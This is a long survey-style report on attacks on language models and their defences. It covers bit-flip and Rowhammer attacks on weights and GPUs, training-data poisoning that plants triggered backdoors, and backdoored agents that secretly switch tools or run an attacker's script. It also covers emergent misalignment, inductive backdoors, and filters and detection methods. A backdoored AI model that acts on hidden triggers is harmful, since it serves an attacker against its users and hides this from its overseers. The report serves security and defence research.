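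The first test of the attack used WebShop, a benchmark in which an agent shops for products. The trigger was an ordinary product word such as "sneakers", and the attacker wanted the agent to select a particular brand. Across six models, the agent selected that brand in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases where the user's request contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it made the same choice as before the attack 90% to 100% of the time. Most backdoors require someone to put the trigger in the input, but here users supply it themselves when they ask for sneakers.

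The attack was much less reliable when the trigger appeared later, for example in a list of products that a tool had returned. Its success rate then ranged from 22.2% to 94.4%. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the longer text the model reads at that stage, in which a single word has less influence. For one model, that text was more than seven times the length of the user's request.

In another test, the attacker tried to change which tool the agent used without changing its final answer. For example, the agent might search a different shopping site but still recommend the same shoes. The attack succeeded between 67.3% and 100% of the time. A user who checks only the final answer would have no reason to suspect it, even though it could send business or search data to a company the attacker chose.

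### Why some models resist

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) give a more mixed picture of whether one flip can ruin any model. They used five existing methods to choose bits in three INT8 language models, took the top 64 from each method, and simulated the flips one at a time. They then tested the models on 1,140 MMLU questions.

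For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, four of the five methods made 256 nominations in total, and none cut accuracy by a tenth, from 54.4% to about 49%. The other method, which Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019, found five bits that did, and three of them cut accuracy by at least half. The same five methods each found between 0 and 64 damaging bits in Llama-2-7B and between 1 and 63 in Mistral-7B. The most successful method on those two models found none in Gemma.

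One of the five was the no-data method from Galil and colleagues, which found at most one such bit in any of the three models. This is compatible with their result on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a different model in which they flipped two bits together, but it suggests that their headline example is unusually fragile. In their own tests, it took at least four sign flips for Qwen3-4B to lose 90% of its accuracy, and 17 for Nemotron Nano, a Llama-based model.

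Gemma's resistance may come partly from the number format. Guo and colleagues tested a later and larger model, Gemma 3 12B, and found no single bit flip in its 8-bit numbers that took it below chance on either of their tests. When they also allowed flips in its remaining 16-bit numbers, they found 22 that did so on MMLU. Wang, Larson and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may produce fewer extreme values while running, but haven't tested this.

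A model's size doesn't predict its sensitivity to bit flips well. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in BF16 and found 53 single flips that each took the 1.7-billion-weight version below chance on MMLU, compared with 15 for the 4-billion version and 40 for the 14-billion version. The sensitive bits often cluster in one part of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, many were in a single component, but Guo and colleagues still found 18 elsewhere after excluding that whole component from the attack.

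None of these counts shows how many dangerous bits a model has. Guo and colleagues tried only 100 candidates at a time, and each method nominated only 64 of the billions of bits in Gemma-2-2B. As with exploits in ordinary software, failing to find a dangerous bit is weak evidence that none exists.

A test of accuracy can also fail to reveal damage. One method found at least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B that reduced accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions. Most of the flips that caused this kind of repetition made the model favour the letter A.

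An attacker may not need the target model's exact weights. Many systems that answer questions about images contain an adapted version of a public language model. Wang, Larson and colleagues chose bits in the public version of Llama-2-7B, then flipped the bits at the same positions in three such systems. All 64 bits from the most successful method cut accuracy by at least half, even though the weights at those positions could differ from the public ones.

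### Has any attack reached open-ended control?

None of these attacks lets the attacker keep giving the model new instructions. The table shows what each one required and achieved.

| Study | Models | Number format | What the attacker knows | Flips | Real memory hardware | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Seven language models | BF16 and INT8 | All weights, plus sample inputs | Usually 1 | None reported | Damage |
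| Galil and colleagues | Image models and three language models | Floating point | The stored weights only, or one run on random input | 1 or 2 in the strongest cases | None reported | Damage |
| Lin and colleagues | Four mixture-of-experts language models | Not specified | All weights | 6 to 120 | No full attack on hardware | Targeted control, narrowly |
| Li and colleagues | Image classifiers | 32-bit floating point | All weights, plus sample images | 1 | Yes, DDR3 and DDR4 | Targeted control |
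| *TFL* | Three language models | BF16 and INT8 | All weights, plus sample questions | Fewer than 50 | Rowhammer set-up on DDR3, also tested on DDR4 | Targeted control |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Language models inside agents | 8-bit | All weights and the agent's workflow | Up to 50 | None reported | Targeted control |
| Wang, Larson and colleagues | Three language models and nine image-and-text systems | INT8 | All weights of the public language model | 1 | None, simulated only | Damage |

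In each case of targeted control, the attacker decides on the behaviour before choosing the bits. An attacker who has made an agent favour one brand of sneakers would have to flip more bits to make it favour another. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch between weights and triggers, but each new weight requires another flip.

On Dullien's linked-list server, one flipped bit let the attacker set off a series of unplanned operations by sending more messages. The trigger in a backdoored classifier also causes unplanned behaviour, but the result is the same every time, so if the classifier is a weird machine, it has only one instruction.

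PrisonBreak, an earlier attack cited in *TFL*, comes closest to open-ended control. With fewer than 25 bit flips, it made language models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. This removes a restriction for anyone who can already send the model requests, but it doesn't give an outsider that access or make the model obey an attacker over its user.

The seven studies in the table show that steering a language model usually takes more flips than breaking it, and that the number of flips needed rises as the chosen behaviour moves further from what the model would do anyway. None of the studies attempted open-ended control, so their results can't show that it is impossible.

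## Can an attacker flip those bits in practice, and what protects them?

Researchers have flipped bits in the memory of real machines to ruin image classifiers and to take over whole computers. They did this only on some hardware, and only with a program already running on it. In most studies of flipped weights, the attacker can pick the ideal bit, but on a real machine the attacker can use only the bits that will flip.

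### How Rowhammer works

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge slowly leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program makes the memory open a row, the cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Permission checks don't prevent this, because the program reads only its own memory, even though the bit that flips may belong to another program or to the operating system.

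Researchers first described Rowhammer in 2014, and it has become easier to cause as manufacturers have made memory cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which a row had to open 139,000 times before a bit flipped in DDR3 memory, but only 10,000 times in the newer DDR4. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used Rowhammer to gain the privileges of the kernel, the most powerful part of an operating system. Memory makers added a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but researchers have found ways around it in both DDR4 and DDR5.

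An attacker first needs to run a program on the same machine as the target. An ordinary user account is enough, but sending questions to a hosted chatbot isn't. Large neural networks mostly run on graphics cards (GPUs), which have their own memory, and the attacker's program has to run on the GPU to attack that memory. A cloud customer can do this by renting time on a shared GPU.

The memory also has to be vulnerable, which varies between types of chip and even between individual chips. Finally, the target data has to be in a cell that flips, and the cell has to flip in the right direction. A cell that only changes from 0 to 1 can't change a bit that is already 1.

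### The first flips on a graphics card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They searched about 1% of its 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and found eight bits that flipped. The same methods produced no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on the A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type of memory, HBM2e.

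They then tested four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim shared the card, and its error correction was off. They tried each flip 50 times per model, hitting a different weight each time. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit. In its most damaging attempt, one of these reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what guessing among 1,000 categories would give. The other two flips changed fraction bits and never lowered any model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

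The damage depended much more on which bit flipped than on which weight contained it. With one of the two damaging flips, eight attempts removed more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. This fits an earlier finding by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues that almost half of the weights in image classifiers are vulnerable to such a flip. Models with 32-bit weights lost much less accuracy, but only because none of the eight flips happened to hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number.

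These attacks only caused damage. Steering a model on real hardware is possible but harder, because it can require flipping a dozen particular bits, each of which has to be in a suitable cell. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies PrisonBreak, which made language models comply with harmful requests, as a Rowhammer attack on GPUs.

### Flipping a model's code

Developers sometimes compile a neural network's structure into a standalone program of machine instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in those instructions and left the weights unchanged in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025).

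Chen and colleagues studied 16 compiled models and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, and one flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks. Quantised models were no more resistant than the others, although earlier attacks on weights had needed up to 23 times as many flips to break them.

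The attacker in this study knows the model's structure, which is often public, but not its weights. Many of the same bits were vulnerable in every compiled model with a given structure. When the researchers picked from these shared bits, about 70% of their picks worked against the victim model, compared with 2% for a simpler search. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weaker protection than most studies of bit flips imply, at least for compiled models on ordinary processors.

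### From one flip to the whole computer

In 2026, researchers presented three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that corrupt a GPU's page tables rather than a model's weights. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory locations, and the GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as the weights. In GPUBreach, a flip makes an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table. The attacker can then edit the second table with ordinary writes and reach any part of the card's memory.

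Unlike a weight, which is an ordinary number, a page table entry holds an address, like those in Dullien's linked lists. Flipping a bit in that entry changes which memory the attacker's program can access from then on.

On an A6000, Lin, Yan and colleagues used this access to copy secret keys from another program and weights from a language model. They also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's math library, leaving the models' weights unchanged. An attacker with the same access could read all of a model's weights, which most weight attacks require the attacker to know already. The attacker could also write new weights directly instead of depending on which memory cells flip.

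The attacks can also spread from the card to the rest of the computer. The usual barrier is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge need it to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). GeForge then gives an ordinary user a root shell, from which they can run any command on the machine (*GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page about both attacks). Schneier quotes Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, calling the result "complete compromise of the machine". GPUBreach gets a root shell even with the IOMMU on.

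A root shell gives an attacker open-ended control, which no published attack on weights has achieved. This is control of the computer rather than the model, but the attacker can use it to replace the model or change its inputs and outputs.

GeForge also works on a cheaper card, the GeForce RTX 3060, which is common in desktops. The *GeForge slides* report bit flips on it, and Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* puts the count at 1,171, compared with 202 on an A6000.

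Later in the year, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, made flips far more common. On the A5000, they found 377,552 flips per gigabyte, or about one bit in 23,000. On the A6000, a page-table attack, including the search for a usable flip, took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with theirs.

| Attack | Vulnerable cards include | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Shown with error correction on? | IOMMU | Strongest effect |
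|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | No | Not relevant | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | No | Off, to reach main memory | Root shell |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | No | On or off | Root shell |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | No | Off, to reach main memory | Reading and writing all main memory |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Yes, on the A6000 | On or off, depending on the type of error | Root access |

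### What error-correcting memory guarantees

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC), as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data. In the usual design, any two valid blocks, including their check bits, differ in at least four bits.

- After one flip, the block is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid block, so the hardware can repair it.
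- After two flips, the block may be equally close to several valid ones. The hardware can detect the error but can't tell which block was the original.
- After three flips, the block may be one step from a wrong but valid one. The hardware then changes a fourth bit and reports a successful repair.

Lin, Qu and colleagues infer from their tests that ECC on NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards protects 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights. ECC would repair the single flip in a one-bit attack on a model. An attacker would need at least three flips among the same eight weights to change them undetected.

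The four earlier GPU attacks all fail with ECC on because they produce too few flips for several to fall in the same block. GPUThor produces enough for that to happen. With ECC off, the researchers sampled small parts of the memory on four cards and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. When they turned ECC on in the A6000, the hardware detected 94 errors and wrongly repaired one triple flip.

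Even a detected error does harm, because it stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour, which the researchers estimate would put a cloud machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day. The card also keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, which was long enough to use a corrupted page table and gain root access if the IOMMU was off. The triple flip led to root access even with the IOMMU on. These attacks took about four days to prepare and minutes at most to run.

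The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says GPUThor gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The researchers showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three and the provider gave them no way to switch ECC on.

ECC takes up about 6% of a GDDR6 card's memory. In Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Laptops and desktops typically don't offer ECC, according to heise's *GPUBreach*.

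ECC can also help reveal an attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects and an administrator can look for a sudden rise. But GPUThor found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger codes survive more flips per block, but they use more memory and are slower.

### Separating customers and devices

Rowhammer works between neighbouring rows in the same bank, a subdivision of a memory chip. Cloud companies can therefore protect customers from one another by giving them separate banks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory this way, and its confidential computing mode gives each customer at least one whole card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar conclude that either one prevents their attack on another customer's model, though they didn't test whether other Rowhammer attacks would still work.

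Separating customers does little to protect a workstation with one owner, because an untrusted program running there can use GPUBreach or GPUThor to gain administrator privileges.

The IOMMU is meant to contain a compromised card. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance on GPUThor. NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit an attack's spread from the card to the rest of the computer, and recommends using it together with ECC. OSG adds that a driver update won't fully fix a hardware fault.

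The IOMMU limits which memory the card can write to, but it doesn't check the data being written. GPUBreach corrupts data in a region that the card is allowed to change. The driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges, uses that data without checking it and then writes to memory it shouldn't. Lin, Yan and colleagues recommend that the driver copy everything it receives from the card to a separate area and check it before use. This essentially applies LangSec's rule of recognising input before processing it to a device that programmers had treated as part of the trusted computer.

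### Checking the model itself

Software can also detect changes to the weights, for example by computing a checksum, a short number derived from a block of weights, when the model loads and checking later that recomputing it gives the same result. An attacker who can choose several flips might find a combination that leaves a simple checksum the same. A message authentication code prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. Lin, Yan and colleagues expect that such codes, applied to page tables, would stop GPUBreach completely.

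A check of this kind shows only that the weights were intact when it ran, so a later flip can affect every answer until the next check. Checking more often shortens that period but takes more computing time.

Redundancy means keeping spare copies of the weights. A program can detect corruption by comparing two copies, and with three it can correct the corruption by majority vote. This protects against any number of flips in one copy, but it uses far more memory than ECC. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes 8 GB, so three copies need 24 GB.

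A range limit replaces any weight or intermediate result that is far outside its normal range. It should work well against the enormous numbers that exponent flips produce, including those in GPUHammer. But a limit on the weights alone would not have caught the flips that Guo and colleagues chose, because those flips kept each weight within its layer's normal range.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar suggest using checksums and "honeypot" neurons on GPUs. Honeypot neurons are decoys meant to attract an attacker's flips. They didn't measure how well either defence works on GPUs or how much overhead it adds. All of these defences protect the weights, so they can miss flips in a compiled model's code, as Chen and colleagues point out. An attacker with root access could also turn these defences off.

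### Which machines are exposed

The four cards on which GPUThor works all use GDDR6 memory and belong to Ampere, a generation NVIDIA introduced in 2020. The attack caused no flips on the tested cards with HBM, the faster GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The researchers suspect that differences in the memory's built-in defences may explain this. The leading data-centre cards, such as the A100 and H100, use HBM, and Lin, Yan and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

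HBM is also vulnerable. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests with specialised equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after a row had been opened about 20,000 times, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. HBM2e and later versions have error correction inside the chip that can repair single flips unnoticed, but researchers have already defeated similar correction in DDR5.

Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards also limit the effect of a detected error to the affected program, so an attacker can't crash everyone else's work as easily. This doesn't help against a triple flip that the hardware fails to detect. NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance, but an earlier notice suggested that several generations of its GPUs might be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

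A card in a data centre can still be vulnerable. Cloud companies rent out workstation cards, including all four that GPUThor works on. NVIDIA also sells a data-centre card with GDDR6, the A10. OSG, which has had A10s in its network, notes that NVIDIA hasn't identified the model as vulnerable.

There is no public report of anyone using these attacks outside a laboratory. TechSpot wrote in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, and OSG's August 2026 advisory mentions no real attacks either. Google paid GPUBreach's discoverers a $600 reward and, according to heise, didn't consider the danger particularly high. The attacks may be getting easier, since The Next Web reported that GPUThor's code would become public on 15 November 2026. Some attacks could also have gone unreported, because a card with ECC off doesn't count corrected errors, and its owner might mistake an attack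 for an ordinary fault.

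## What can a few poisoned training documents do?

Unlike flipping bits, poisoning a model requires no access to the machine that runs it, because the developer's own training on the poisoned documents puts the flaw in the weights. Every copy of the model then has the flaw, and checksums can't detect it because the weights are exactly the ones the developer trained. In published experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, but making an agent run an attacker's commands took far more documents.

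### How a backdoor forms

A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so unexpected tokens cause the largest losses. Suppose a rare phrase appears in a few hundred documents, always followed by the same kind of text. At first the model assigns that text a very low probability, so the loss is high. Training on each new document shifts the weights in a similar direction, until the phrase alone makes the model produce that kind of text.

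Ordinary documents do little to stop this because they don't contain the phrase, so even a million more pages about cooking would give the model no examples of anything else following it. Such documents can still weaken the association indirectly, since training on any document adjusts the same weights.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

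To measure whether the trigger phrase made a model produce gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N is

exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores much higher than normal prose. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

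The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts showing a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger ones. The smallest model was therefore the least affected, even though poison made up the largest share of its data. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in all four sizes.

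### A count instead of a share

The table shows what share of each model's data the 250 documents make up and how many documents an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, the share that earlier studies assumed.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
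| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack on the largest model succeeded with 250 poisoned documents, though matching the 0.007% share that worked in the first row would have taken about 10,800. The largest models had looked the safest because attackers were assumed to need a fixed share of the corpus, and so more documents as it grew. If they instead need a fixed number, a larger corpus doesn't add to their work and gives them more places to publish.

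Another study's results fit this, though less directly. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the data, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured company 3 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and a model with 1.3 billion weights chose it 11 points more often. The larger model had twenty times as much training data, and therefore twenty times as much poisoned text, but larger models may also learn more from each example.

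The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor isn't always 250. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the backdoor required more poisoned examples when they were packed into fewer training steps. In one test, every example in a step was poisoned, and four steps of 1,024 examples each, about 4,000 in total, planted the backdoor no matter how much clean data the model had already seen.

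### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

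For a success rate of 80%, this gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so "near-constant" is accurate, at least within this range. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data just as well.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time. The number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It was 20 at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

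### General damage does follow the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that makes a model worse at everything. They measured how much a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text exceeded that of a clean model, and found that it roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard smooth models of learning predict that a is 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns.

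With bit flips, breaking a model usually takes fewer changes than steering it, but with poisoning the reverse seems to be true. An attacker who wants to degrade a model's general quality needs more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, while one who wants a simple response to a trigger does not. The likely reason is that training on clean documents constantly corrects general damage but rarely corrects the triggered response, because almost none of those documents contain the trigger.

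### An agent that runs an attacker's commands

Most attackers have little use for a model that produces gibberish on cue. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands on the user's computer. They poisoned only the web text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. The poison was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it whenever the trigger appeared.

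About half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data. In the strongest version of the attack, the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, so the victim's own request could contain it. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it wrote the malicious command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of requests, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to get into the agent's input, the largest model wrote the command on only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

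The attacker chooses the command in advance, so this is targeted control of the model. But the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, which gives them open-ended control of the user's computer without changing the model again. This escalation is much like escalation in ordinary programs, and it is possible because the agent can run commands.

A few hundred documents wouldn't achieve this reliably. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and in a single training run the largest model wrote the command on 1.4% of requests. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The kind of document also made a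 large difference. With another design, the same amount of poison and the same file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of requests.

Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the leading models, which are far larger than theirs, but they couldn't afford to test this. The 13-billion-weight model in the 250-document study is also small by current standards.

### Getting into the corpus

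Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish them and hope that a developer collects and keeps them. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, using a large public crawl and the filters from an open language model. They multiplied three probabilities:

- The page accepts text from outsiders: 3.4%
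- The software that extracts text from the page keeps the addition: 71.9%
- The page passes the filters for language and quality: 5.5%

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to write to about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider it feasible with automation. They simulated the additions instead of posting on real sites, so they may have missed spam protections. Companies may also use different filters.

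Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims. The attack in the 250-document study might therefore fail against a developer who rewrites everything, but less obvious poison, such as false claims, could get through. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by their access to the corpus, not by how many documents they could write.

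### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. When they continued pretraining, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

A more targeted remedy, fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, worked much faster. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. But these examples trained the models directly against the hidden behaviour, and a developer would need to know what the attacker had planted to choose them.

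Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training after pretraining, including safety training and practice with real commands. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The agents learned to use tools from the clean data, but nothing in it contradicted what they had learned about the trigger.

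Studies also disagree about whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect after further training. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who studied company preferences, found that the largest model kept less. With poison at 0.1% of the data, their smallest and largest models both favoured the chosen company by about 19 points more than clean models did. Clean fine-tuning reduced this to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, so it affected ordinary answers, which fine-tuning also changes. That could explain the different results, but nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models.

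### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly when asked about topics unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as teaching material. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The model may have learned something more general about what kind of assistant it is.

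*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, shows that harmless data can cause such shifts. A model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another experiment, which Schneier quotes in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, used 90 facts that match Hitler's biography but are individually harmless and don't identify him. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona.

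Betley and colleagues also created what they call an inductive backdoor. In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, the title character is a villain, but in the sequels he is good. They fine-tuned a model only on the good Terminator's behaviour. When they told it that the year was 1984, it became malicious.

In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger and the behaviour appear together in the training data, and the model learns to connect them. In this one, the data contained neither the trigger date nor any bad behaviour, so a filter for harmful examples would find nothing to remove. The model inferred both from what it had already learned about the films.

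### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to a poisoned fine-tuning set can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

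This relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data to another model with the same starting weights. But clean data also strengthened poison in experiments that didn't depend on subliminal learning. Trained with 600 outdated bird names tied to a user named Michael, an 8-billion-weight model adopted the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of replies to him. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users raised the rate to 71.9%.

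Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In simplified form, the model estimates

trait = a × task + b × trigger

where task and trigger are each 1 if present and 0 if not. In the poisoned examples, both are always present, so the data determine only the sum a + b, and the model tends to credit the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the trait. They push a towards zero, which leaves b to explain the trait.

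The backdoor needs clean examples as well as a minimum number of poisoned ones. With the total fixed at 30,000 number lists, it was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

| Type of attack | Trigger in the training data? | Hidden behaviour in the training data? |
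|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| German backdoor from number lists | Yes | No |
| Inductive backdoor | No | No |

In the last two cases, each example is harmless on its own, and the danger comes from the dataset as a whole. This is a problem for any filter that, like a LangSec recogniser, accepts or rejects one input at a time.

### Filtering and its cost

Filtering is difficult even when the poison is visible. In Souly and colleagues' study, an attack with 100 poisoned documents failed and one with 250 worked, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 might have stopped the attack. But if an attacker planted 2,500, the same filter would miss 1,000, and it would have to catch 96% to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything.

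A strict filter also throws away good data. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, the largest model's corpus would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly removed 5% of them would discard almost 8 million to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports measured error rates for a filter on images with captions. The filter removed between 5% and 10% of clean data from single sources. It removed 20% of a clean mixture, including 41% of the examples from one source. Text filters may do better or worse, but web text also comes from a mixture of sources.

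*Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents fine-tuning poison that seems able to survive defences applied to the data. In tests with 30 public figures, the poison made models favour many of them, but the strength of the effect varied unpredictably from person to person.

Developers can use a document's provenance, or where it came from, to reduce the risk without recognising the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest separating a page's own text from what visitors add, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new additions with suspicion. These measures would lose some useful text but would also limit attacks that no one has thought of yet. Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because they move second and can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed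 to a set of documents.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Souly and colleagues review several ways to detect or disable a backdoor after training. Developers can look for anomalies in the input, such as a string of very unlikely tokens. But real inputs contain many harmless anomalies, and a trigger like a company's name in a file path isn't anomalous at all. Developers can also try to reconstruct the trigger from suspicious neurons, or reword the input so that the trigger no longer matches, though rewording can fail if the trigger depends on the text's meaning. Other options are to remove suspicious neurons or train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from normal ones.

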